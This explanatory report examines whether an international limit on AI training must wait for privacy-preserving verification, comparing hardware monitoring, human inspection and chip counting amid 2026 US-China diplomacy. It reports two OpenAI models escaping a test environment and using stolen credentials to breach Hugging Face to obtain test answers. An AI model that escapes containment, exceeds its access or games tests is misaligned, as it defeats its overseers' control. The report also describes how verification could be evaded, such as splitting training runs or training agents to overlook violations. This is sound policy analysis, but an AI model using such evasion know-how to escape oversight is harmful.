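# Does an international limit on AI training have to wait for privacy-preserving verification technology?

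## Limits on AI training and what it takes to verify them

A training limit caps or bans some of the computation used to make artificial intelligence (AI) models. An international limit would bind several governments at once, and it would mean little without the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit exists. Governments that agreed to one would want evidence that their rivals were complying, and people who study the problem disagree about what kind of evidence would be enough. Some argue that no limit can work until monitoring technology can detect violations without revealing anything else. Others would send in human inspectors now. Many would start with inspectors and add technology as it matures.

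### Training, inference and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far its output is from the right one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both run on AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations in parallel, and the same chip can be used for inference and training on the same day. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast network connections.

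Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total is a simple product:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

In 2024 the most powerful systems took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach that total in about three days, and one with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days. Verifying a FLOP cap therefore means checking how many chips a country has, where they are, what they are doing and for how long.

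Researchers call this quantity "compute", and they usually define limits by it because the other ingredients of AI are harder to measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to focus on compute. First, developers need it to build advanced models, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips, which are physical, are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Third, a government can withhold chips from someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Fourth, inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Fifth, only a few companies are important to the chip supply, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also notes that researchers cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough for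 one party to prove much about them to another.

Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed cap would become less restrictive each year unless the parties lowered it.

### What a verifier has to check

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is how the other parties respond if it is not, which might include imposing sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or leaving the agreement. Good evidence does not guarantee a response, but a government that intends to respond needs evidence first. The party whose computers are examined is called the prover, and the party that examines them is called the verifier. In an agreement between rival states, each state has both roles.

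Wasil and colleagues want a verification method to give warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, and to be very likely to detect a violation. They apply this standard to two kinds of violation, and most of the later argument depends on the distinction between them.

The first task is to check that declared compute, meaning chips whose location and owner the prover has reported, is being used as the owner says. A site registered for inference can also host a training run, and in the example above three days of misuse would cross a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is to find hidden compute, meaning chips that the prover has not reported. The verifier only has to find collections large enough to finish a forbidden run in a useful time, and the site with 1,000 chips would take most of a year. Neither task can replace the other, because even flawless monitoring of every registered data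 centre would not reveal an unregistered one, and a complete census of chips would not show what they are computing.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods into three families. National technical means let a state gather information from outside without permission, through satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. Access-dependent methods rely on inspectors visiting data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers. Whole-lab inspection, a 2026 proposal to open AI companies and their records to foreign inspectors, also fits this family. Hardware-dependent methods use chips, or devices attached to them, to report the chips' location or workload (the job they are running). Many of these designs add cryptography so that the party being checked cannot alter the report.

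No verification method is foolproof, so the usual approach is to combine several that cover each other's gaps. But the methods are not interchangeable. Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that inspectors visiting a data centre could establish its size, but would probably need chips that log their own activity to catch an unauthorised training run there. This is a judgement rather than a test result, and it applies only to site visits. Inspectors who could also read a company's internal records would have more evidence.

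A check is privacy-preserving if it shows whether an agreed claim about a computation is true and reveals nothing else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simple case that some recent chips already support. A developer has a secret model and an evaluator has secret test questions. Both read and approve a program that puts the questions to the model and calculates a score. The program then runs in an isolated part of the chip, and each side learns the score but nothing about the other's input. The Board warns that this isolation would probably not withstand every attack a state could attempt.

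For a training limit, the program would have to check a different kind of claim. Governments might want to verify, for example, that a given set of chips is doing inference and no training, which is one of the examples in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the demand for it. In such a scheme, the verifier would learn whether the claim is true, while the weights, the training data and the customers' data would stay with their owner.

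### How the question became pressing in 2026

AI verification was a specialist subject until the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Days later, on July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

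The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the signers appealed to government because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want an outside body that can confirm that everyone has slowed at once.

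Amodei went further on September 12, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) lists the essay's three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, the companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, and would take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised similar access for evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Demis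 Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

On September 14, President Donald Trump called the pressure for an AI slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In his essay, Anthropic's CEO had also urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times read it as a plan to contain China.

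The two governments were already discussing narrower AI issues. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Beijing in May to open an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports his view that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival. He was talking about sharing technology in general, but inspection would also require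 some openness.

In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The article also reports that Washington brought in new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

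Trump's position is unclear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA quotes a declaration against "any form of globalist regulation". Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15 (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced so far caps training, so neither has had to say publicly what inspection it would accept.

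### Three claims in one

The view that a training limit must wait for privacy-preserving verification combines three claims: that a limit needs verification, that the verification must preserve secrets, and that the technology for this must exist before the limit starts. Someone can accept the first claim and reject either of the others, though people often treat the three as one.

The need for verification is the least disputed point. Wasil and colleagues write that nations might be much readier to agree on rules they can reliably check. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic also treats effective verification as a condition for a pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together. States do sometimes reach understandings without verification, and the one Bessent described in November appears to be an example. But each side would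 lose little if the other quietly broke that understanding in peacetime. A government that kept to a training limit while its rival cheated could fall behind in a technology that both regard as decisive.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even basic facts such as a data centre's location and capacity could reveal something of strategic value. A government might still let a rival see some information. How much would depend on what it gets to see in return and how much it fears the training that the limit would prevent. Supporters of whole-lab inspection agree that a limit needs verification, and would give up a good deal of secrecy to get it.

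The claim about timing could be false even if the other two are true. A government might insist on keeping its secrets in the long run and still accept cruder checks for the first few years. The July statement's central request mentions neither secrecy nor a date at which limits could begin, though the statement can be read as an argument for waiting because it says that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours an incremental start with other techniques, such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify, since sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install. Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware could ever work for rival states. The most optimistic estimate that the Board reports is two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale. The most pessimistic is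 that it cannot be done at all, in which case a limit that had to wait for the hardware would never start.

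## The case for waiting until privacy-preserving verification is ready

The view that a training limit has to wait is easiest to assess as a set of premises. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government will not keep to a limit unless it can check that its rivals are keeping to it too.
2. A government will not accept checks that expose its secrets to those rivals.
3. The tools that could check compliance without exposing secrets cannot yet withstand a hostile state.

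If all three premises are true, a limit adopted now would have no checks that both sides accept and trust. Countries whose courts and companies take treaties seriously would obey it, while a less scrupulous rival could keep training in secret. Governments should therefore develop the verification tools first and agree on the limit afterwards.

The third premise covers two kinds of failure, and a useful monitoring tool has to be secure against both. The state that owns the computers might feed the tool false information so that a forbidden training run looks like ordinary inference. The state that receives the reports might break into the tool and steal model weights or military data.

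Few people dispute the first premise, but it has an exception. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", as quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei wrote that the lead US companies hold over China limits a slowdown within democracies. This implies that a leading country can slow down by less than its lead without checking on anyone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would also slow them down. The article concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead. Even on that estimate, the exception would not cover a halt of several years, and it would not apply to China, which has no lead.

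The best-known critics of waiting do not dispute the third premise either, and most of the disagreement is about the second. If the second premise is false, governments could send inspectors into each other's AI companies, and the state of the tools would matter much less. That premise is about what governments would tolerate, which is a matter of degree. A state that would never hand over model weights might still let foreigners count its chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly how much access it would allow, so both sides of the debate are guessing.

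The argument also assumes that the tools will be good enough in time for a limit to be useful. Someone who accepts the three premises but doubts this assumption has no reason to wait, and should conclude that a workable limit will never come.

### Who holds this view

The best-known statement of the case for waiting is in an article that opposes it, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), which defends whole-lab inspection. According to the article, unnamed "skeptics" claim that countries would refuse any monitoring that leaked their trade secrets, that China could defeat today's tools, for example by extracting the secret keys from a chip, and that a slowdown might have to wait for years of research. Several named authors have defended parts of this argument, but they draw different conclusions from it.

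Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Each laboratory would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped, which the company considers much harder than verifying earlier arms control agreements. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a laboratory that secretly kept going could take the lead.

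This amounts to the first premise plus the claim that adequate verification does not exist yet. Anthropic does not say that verification must preserve secrets, so either foreign inspectors or a cryptographic device could meet its condition as written. The company also notes that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and says, "We don't have that long."

The July statement from AI company employees, which asked for tools and not yet for a slowdown, is similar in this respect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, strongly endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Until shortly before then, Mowshowitz had opposed forcing laboratories to slow down because the tools for doing so were poor and the step would be premature. This argument for waiting has little to do with secrecy. But after OpenAI's models broke into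 Hugging Face, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, states part of the third premise in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris expects a deadly AI accident to drive Trump and Xi into direct talks. The United States would then need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris thinks current technology cannot provide that confidence. The concern is undetected cheating, and Harris wants verification tools ready because a deal may come suddenly.

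Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, replied to Anthropic in June. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists four obstacles that the company acknowledges:

- There is too little time to build a verification regime.
- Past arms control is a poor model for AI.
- Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
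- Chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part.

Goldstein adds a fifth obstacle, that China is unlikely to cooperate, and points out that Anthropic's discussion never mentions the country. The fourth obstacle is also Goldstein's own: a pause would be unenforceable without control of the chip supply chain, including physical means of verification. That point is sound, but the sentence quoted from Anthropic, about progress depending on available compute, describes a future in which AI systems build their successors and is not about enforcing a pause. None of the five obstacles concerns the privacy of the inspected party. Goldstein ends by favouring a collective effort despite the odds.

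Harack (2026) gives the best reason for preferring privacy-preserving tools to inspectors in the Lawfare article *AI Verification*. A human inspector notices and remembers things unrelated to the agreement, whereas both governments can read a program line by line to make sure that it retains only the agreed result. Harack argues that such tools could let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a treaty without giving up their secrets.

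Harack accepts the third premise only for the most sensitive data. Harack thinks confidential computing, the isolation that some AI chips already offer, is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but that it would be unwise to rely on it for state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, Harack proposes a stronger system in which the prover's chips would produce commitments, or cryptographic fingerprints of data, as they work. The prover would hand over these commitments early and later take the data itself to a highly secure data centre overseen by both sides. There, the commitments would reveal any alteration, and agreed tests would check the computation against the rules. The verifier's tests could also stay secret, since a prover who knew them in advance could prepare computations that passed but still broke the spirit of the agreement.

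Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, and wants governments and companies to start with existing technology in the meantime. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an earlier report by Harack and colleagues, also finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. It estimates that rules for AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if serious efforts begin.

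The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, comes closest to a reasoned case for putting the technology first. In a report on the July statement, it argues that a reliable international agreement today would probably require intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better tools would let governments restrict only the most dangerous activities, while without them "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. On this view, a limit is possible now but would be crude. That position is more defensible than the claim that no limit can work yet, and it shifts the argument to whether the drawbacks of a crude limit are acceptable, as they might be to a government that feared AI enough.

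IFP describes the tools as immature and optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. Its main proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, co-led by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would supply researchers with hardware, a serious bottleneck because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. It would also coordinate building a data centre whose workloads outsiders can verify.

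The plan includes a competition in which each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to run inference but no training. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved a rival had broken one. IFP acknowledges that no such contest could reproduce what a leading state would attempt against a real agreement. Success would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the third premise was no longer true.

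IFP also plans for a deal that comes before the tools are ready. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the work of judging compliance, and IFP recommends that the agencies start locating foreign data centres and learning how those centres are used. Meanwhile, American and Chinese officials could use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether to check each other directly or appoint a third party.

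Tim Fist of IFP and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, discussed the same question on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. The host, Tristan Harris, said that nuclear arms control had been impossible until the technology to verify it existed. Egan made a weaker claim, that governments do not need to agree yet on what to restrict, but the technology should be ready when they do. Amodo, which is building a pilot verification system, says that the United States and China need such technology to pace AI development, but expects it to arrive in stages and to work alongside audits, intelligence and whistleblowers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

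### Why better tools might not settle the matter

All of these authors assume that better tools would make an agreement easier, but Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives reasons to doubt it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the security publication War on the Rocks, he argues that familiar verification problems interact in the case of AI, so that solving one can make another worse.

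Daley's test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. To judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The same information could show how quickly the country can mobilise computing power in a crisis, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even if each report is narrow, a series of them could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages could show how reliable the country's computers are. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival's future AI might infer from data stored today.

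An inspected state that fears such inferences restricts what it provides, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of espionage. Better technology does not necessarily break this loop, because an AI system that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. Daley writes that a stronger monitor "can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

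The argument supports the second premise, since it explains why a government might refuse even modest checks. But it also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to wait until the tools are ready, because someone has to decide what "ready" means, and Daley regards that as a political decision. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, for instance, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and seismologists chose neither number. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more, can limit what a rival learns from a check, but governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a limit could treat every conceivable method of cheating as evidence that the tools need more work, and so prolong the wait indefinitely.

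Qian came across a similar problem in Washington. Several people there said the United States should extend its lead over China before slowing down, but none could say how large a lead would be enough.

The strength of Daley's loop depends on how the checks are designed. A yearly statement that a site has followed the rules reveals far less than hourly readings of its power use. Daley therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability," meaning that the evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitor collected and kept. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. The article also recommends that the two sides test candidate systems together, in short cycles, before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades preparing the verification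 system for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and Daley does not think AI allows that much time.

Daley's example is also easier in one respect than a training limit, because an agreement to give warning lets both countries keep developing AI, so neither loses much by complying. Under a cap, a country would gain more by cheating, and any remaining doubt about compliance would be harder to accept.

### Sceptics who would not sign even with better tools

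Other authors agree that a limit adopted now would bind only the honest, but do not expect technology to change that. One is Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. His working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, *Regulating AI Development* (2026), identifies three obstacles to controlling AI development worldwide. The first is verification. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. The second is self-interest. States keep agreements when complying requires little sacrifice, and their temptation to cheat will grow as AI becomes more important to military power. The third is that AI also brings better medicine, farming and education, so voters will not support restraint for long.

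Koonin's view differs from the case for waiting mainly because better tools could remove only the first obstacle. A supporter of waiting would sign a treaty once the tools worked. Koonin considers a comprehensive treaty futile because states would still have reasons to break or abandon it. Koonin prefers transparency rules at home, stronger defences and continued American leadership. The paper does support narrow agreements, such as those against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.

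Koonin overstates the first obstacle. Koonin writes that a bedroom could serve as an AI laboratory, which is true of small models. But at the chip speed used in this report's earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, ten chips in a bedroom would need almost 80 years to finish it. Large training runs need large sites that use a lot of power, and those are visible from outside. Koonin is right that outsiders cannot easily tell what such a site is computing, but that is a reason to let in inspectors or monitoring devices. The narrow agreements have a verification problem too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* also recommends controlling dangerous uses of AI over trying to stop its development, but it raises the question of why any other restraint would hold if nobody can verify frontier capability.

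Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give a harsher assessment in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank. They argue that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American law would force American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary, partly because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States instead to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

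Dodge and Hochberg's example about the legal brief concerns how people use a finished model. A training limit restricts how much computation goes into making one, so an inspector could enforce it without having to tell a legal brief from a phishing email. Their alternative of denying chips to China also depends on some of the same evidence as a treaty, because the United States has to know where chips go. They themselves describe Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, as well as smuggling through Singapore. Their stronger point is about motive. If China would sign only to cheat, better monitoring would catch it sooner but would not make the agreement worth having. The case for waiting assumes, more optimistically, that both governments want a limit and lack only the means to trust each other.

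### The cost of waiting

AI is advancing while verification tools mature. IFP notes that OpenAI's Altman has set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher, and in January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be building its own successors within one or two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic estimate for verification hardware is two years. On that estimate, the hardware would reach production in late 2028 if serious work began now, which is after both dates.

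Delay could also make the verifier's job harder. IFP estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. If that continued for two years, the ten chips that now need almost 80 years could produce an equally capable model in about 290 days. Koonin's bedroom laboratory would become less far-fetched, and a verifier trying to keep a country below today's frontier would have to find ever smaller collections of hidden compute.

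The same concern appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict the scale of training and track AI chips. Its drafters believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could undermine it.

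Supporters of waiting can reply that acting too soon also carries risks. A crude limit might stop useful work along with dangerous work, and IFP worries that a frightened public could push politicians into measures such as banning new data centres. If a treaty failed because of undetected cheating, governments could be reluctant to try again. These are good reasons to fund the tools urgently and write rules in advance, but weaker reasons to refuse a limit in an emergency, when the alternative might be no limit at all.

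AI Frontiers proposes starting a slowdown before privacy-preserving verification is ready, with human inspectors checking compliance. The slowdown could last for many years, and the two countries could use that time to develop more sophisticated verification. Research that seems too slow when AI is advancing at full speed might then be fast enough. But the plan requires each government to let its rival's inspectors into its leading AI companies, and according to the second premise, it would refuse.

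## The case that human inspectors are enough

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed whole-lab inspection in an August 2026 AI Frontiers article. It appeared eight days after AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". They argue that inspectors who can see almost everything inside an AI company do not need privacy-preserving tools, so a slowdown could begin as soon as the US and China wanted one. They do not dispute that a hostile state could defeat today's versions of those tools.

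### What the inspectors would see

American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies, and Chinese inspectors inside America's. They would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, where they could examine the hardware by hand and question employees about their work. They would also have read-only access to four kinds of company records:

- messages between employees
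- worklogs, which show what people and experiments have been doing
- code repositories, which hold the company's programs, including those that launch training runs
- compute telemetry, the automatic readings that show which chips are busy and with which jobs

A large company produces far more of this material than a team of people could read, so Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors direct AI agents to search it and pass possible violations to a human. The agents could be the company's own or outside systems that the inspectors trust. A company that wanted to cheat could train its own agent to overlook the evidence, but an outside agent would expose the company's records to a second foreign system.

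Choussat and Khoja compare the inspectors' view of the company to that of a chief information security officer, but inspectors could not change code or start and stop jobs. This restriction would keep foreign officials from disrupting a rival's business. Yet Choussat and Khoja also expect inspectors to limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and to prevent the agents from launching training runs. With read-only access, inspectors could only report a breach, and the company or its government would have to act. Choussat and Khoja do not specify how that would work, how many inspectors each side would send, or what inspectors could take home in their notes.

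### The rules they would check

Choussat and Khoja are more interested in finer restrictions than in a simple cap on training compute. Their main concern is automated AI research, which they fear could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can supervise them. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and find out whether they are for research into more capable models. They would also track how much compute a company uses to run its models internally, because automated research is done by running models.

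Other rules would cover post-training, which follows a model's first and usually largest training run (pre-training) and teaches it skills such as coding. Inspectors would compare the model's abilities before and after. If the gain was too large, governments could forbid the company from releasing the model or reusing the training tasks that produced it. Inspectors could also check which skills a dataset targets, so governments could permit training that makes a model harder to misuse, or better at medicine, while restricting the rest. Governments could not make these distinctions with a FLOP cap, but making them depends on measuring capability, which is difficult. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, concludes that capabilities are still outpacing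 evaluators' ability to test them.

Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre reserved for inference cannot do pre-training. Choussat and Khoja do not explain how to convert such a site, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the weights, whereas a chip that answers text questions sends and receives very little. Engineers could therefore divide the site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. At the chip speed used earlier, one pod would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

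Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Its two main drawbacks are that the connections might be too slow for permitted uses such as generating video, and that new training methods might need less communication between pods.

### Counting chips could start first

Scher and Thiergart claim, more narrowly than Choussat and Khoja, that inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Each country would declare the data centres that house its AI chips and list the chips in a registry. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of them. The sample can be small. If 500 of a site's 10,000 declared chips were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

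An owner might move chips out after the inspectors left. Scher and Thiergart would deal with this by installing cameras to watch the chips and controlling what passes through the entrances, as the United States and Russia did at some nuclear weapons sites. Keeping the chips in a few places would also help. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away, so until then inspectors would have to rely on physical access.

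They are much less confident about checking what the chips compute. They expect it to be difficult to verify that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run, and they say most of the methods in their report need years of research. They also assume a tougher opponent than a company hiding something from a regulator, namely a state that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. So their report supports Choussat and Khoja's general point that access can often make up for missing technology, but not their claim that inspectors could already enforce detailed limits on research.

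How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule they are enforcing. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from the research group AI Futures Project, compares several options, the strictest of which is a ban on all AI research that uses a lot of compute. Governments could enforce that ban through declarations and physical inspections, without opening their computer systems to each other. If they allowed some research to continue, inspectors would have to understand the code well enough to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The full ban would therefore require governments to reveal the least, but it would also prevent the largest amount of useful work.

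### How inspectors would notice an unapproved run

Suppose a company has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips as an inference site, and then secretly uses it for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same chip speed as before, the run would occupy the whole site for about 29 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours. Inspectors with the access that Choussat and Khoja describe could look for it in five ways:

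1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the registry and with the manufacturer's sales records. They see the hardware themselves, so this step depends least on the company.
2. **Read the job log.** Data centres use a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to chips. Inspectors sort its log by compute, and a job that held thousands of chips for four weeks would stand out. The company's own software writes this log.
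3. **Compare activity with customers.** Inference for the public leaves a trail of requests, replies and bills. If the chips are busy but there are few customers, inspectors would ask why. They could read the electricity meter themselves, but the customer records come from the company.
4. **Search the code and storage.** A training run reads a large dataset and regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. AI agents could look for those files, or for a job labelled as inference whose code adjusts weights. They would see only the systems that the company had connected.
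5. **Question the staff.** Equipment fails during a long run on thousands of chips, so several engineers would probably know about it. Their answers are independent of the company's records only if they feel free to speak.

If a company had made no effort to hide the run, inspectors would find it in the job log. A more careful company might split the run into many small jobs and label them as customer work. Inspectors could respond with what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", in which the company has to account for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. This is demanding because the site supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year and the forbidden run needs less than 8% of them. Inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were doing for about 92% of those hours, which they could not do by looking only at the largest jobs.

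Most of the evidence in this example comes from the inspected company. A company acting against its own government's wishes would have to deceive its staff, its regulators and the foreign inspectors, and would probably get caught. But if the government itself ordered the run, it could coordinate the false records and choose engineers who would keep quiet. Choussat and Khoja compare an unapproved run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. Air-traffic controllers have their own radar, though, while inspectors with read-only access would mostly rely on the company's records, unless the two sides also let them install their own instruments or rerun a sample of the jobs.

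### Evidence for the four supporting claims

Choussat and Khoja rely on four empirical claims: that AI companies already record their work, that their secrets already leak, that governments can count chips, and that a country that refused inspection would face effective pressure. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. The best-documented case is Meta. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April that the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta paused the programme in June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company see sensitive data*), so it was already off when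 Choussat and Khoja's article appeared. According to The Information, only some researchers at AI companies record their own work for future models to learn from. This evidence better supports the claim that some companies record their employees some of the time than the claim that most do.

Job and experiment logs matter more than keystrokes for catching a training run, and it is easier to believe that companies keep them, because engineers who share thousands of chips need to know who is using them. But closer monitoring can also expose private data, as it did in the Meta case. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, partly because it could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Meta then let employees switch the tracking off for up to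 30 minutes at a time. An inspector would have to treat every such gap as a chance to hide work, but a company that allowed no gaps would be handing its employees' private data to a foreign government.

Choussat and Khoja's claim that inspection would make little difference to the leaking of secrets is mostly an assertion. They list real ways that secrets leak, including employees who change jobs, published research, bribed insiders and hacking. But the difference inspection would make depends on how much has already leaked and how much more the inspectors would learn, and they estimate neither.

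Chip counting has better support, at least for new chips. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. But they add that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Sales records would help find these older chips, though they show who bought a chip, not necessarily where it is now.

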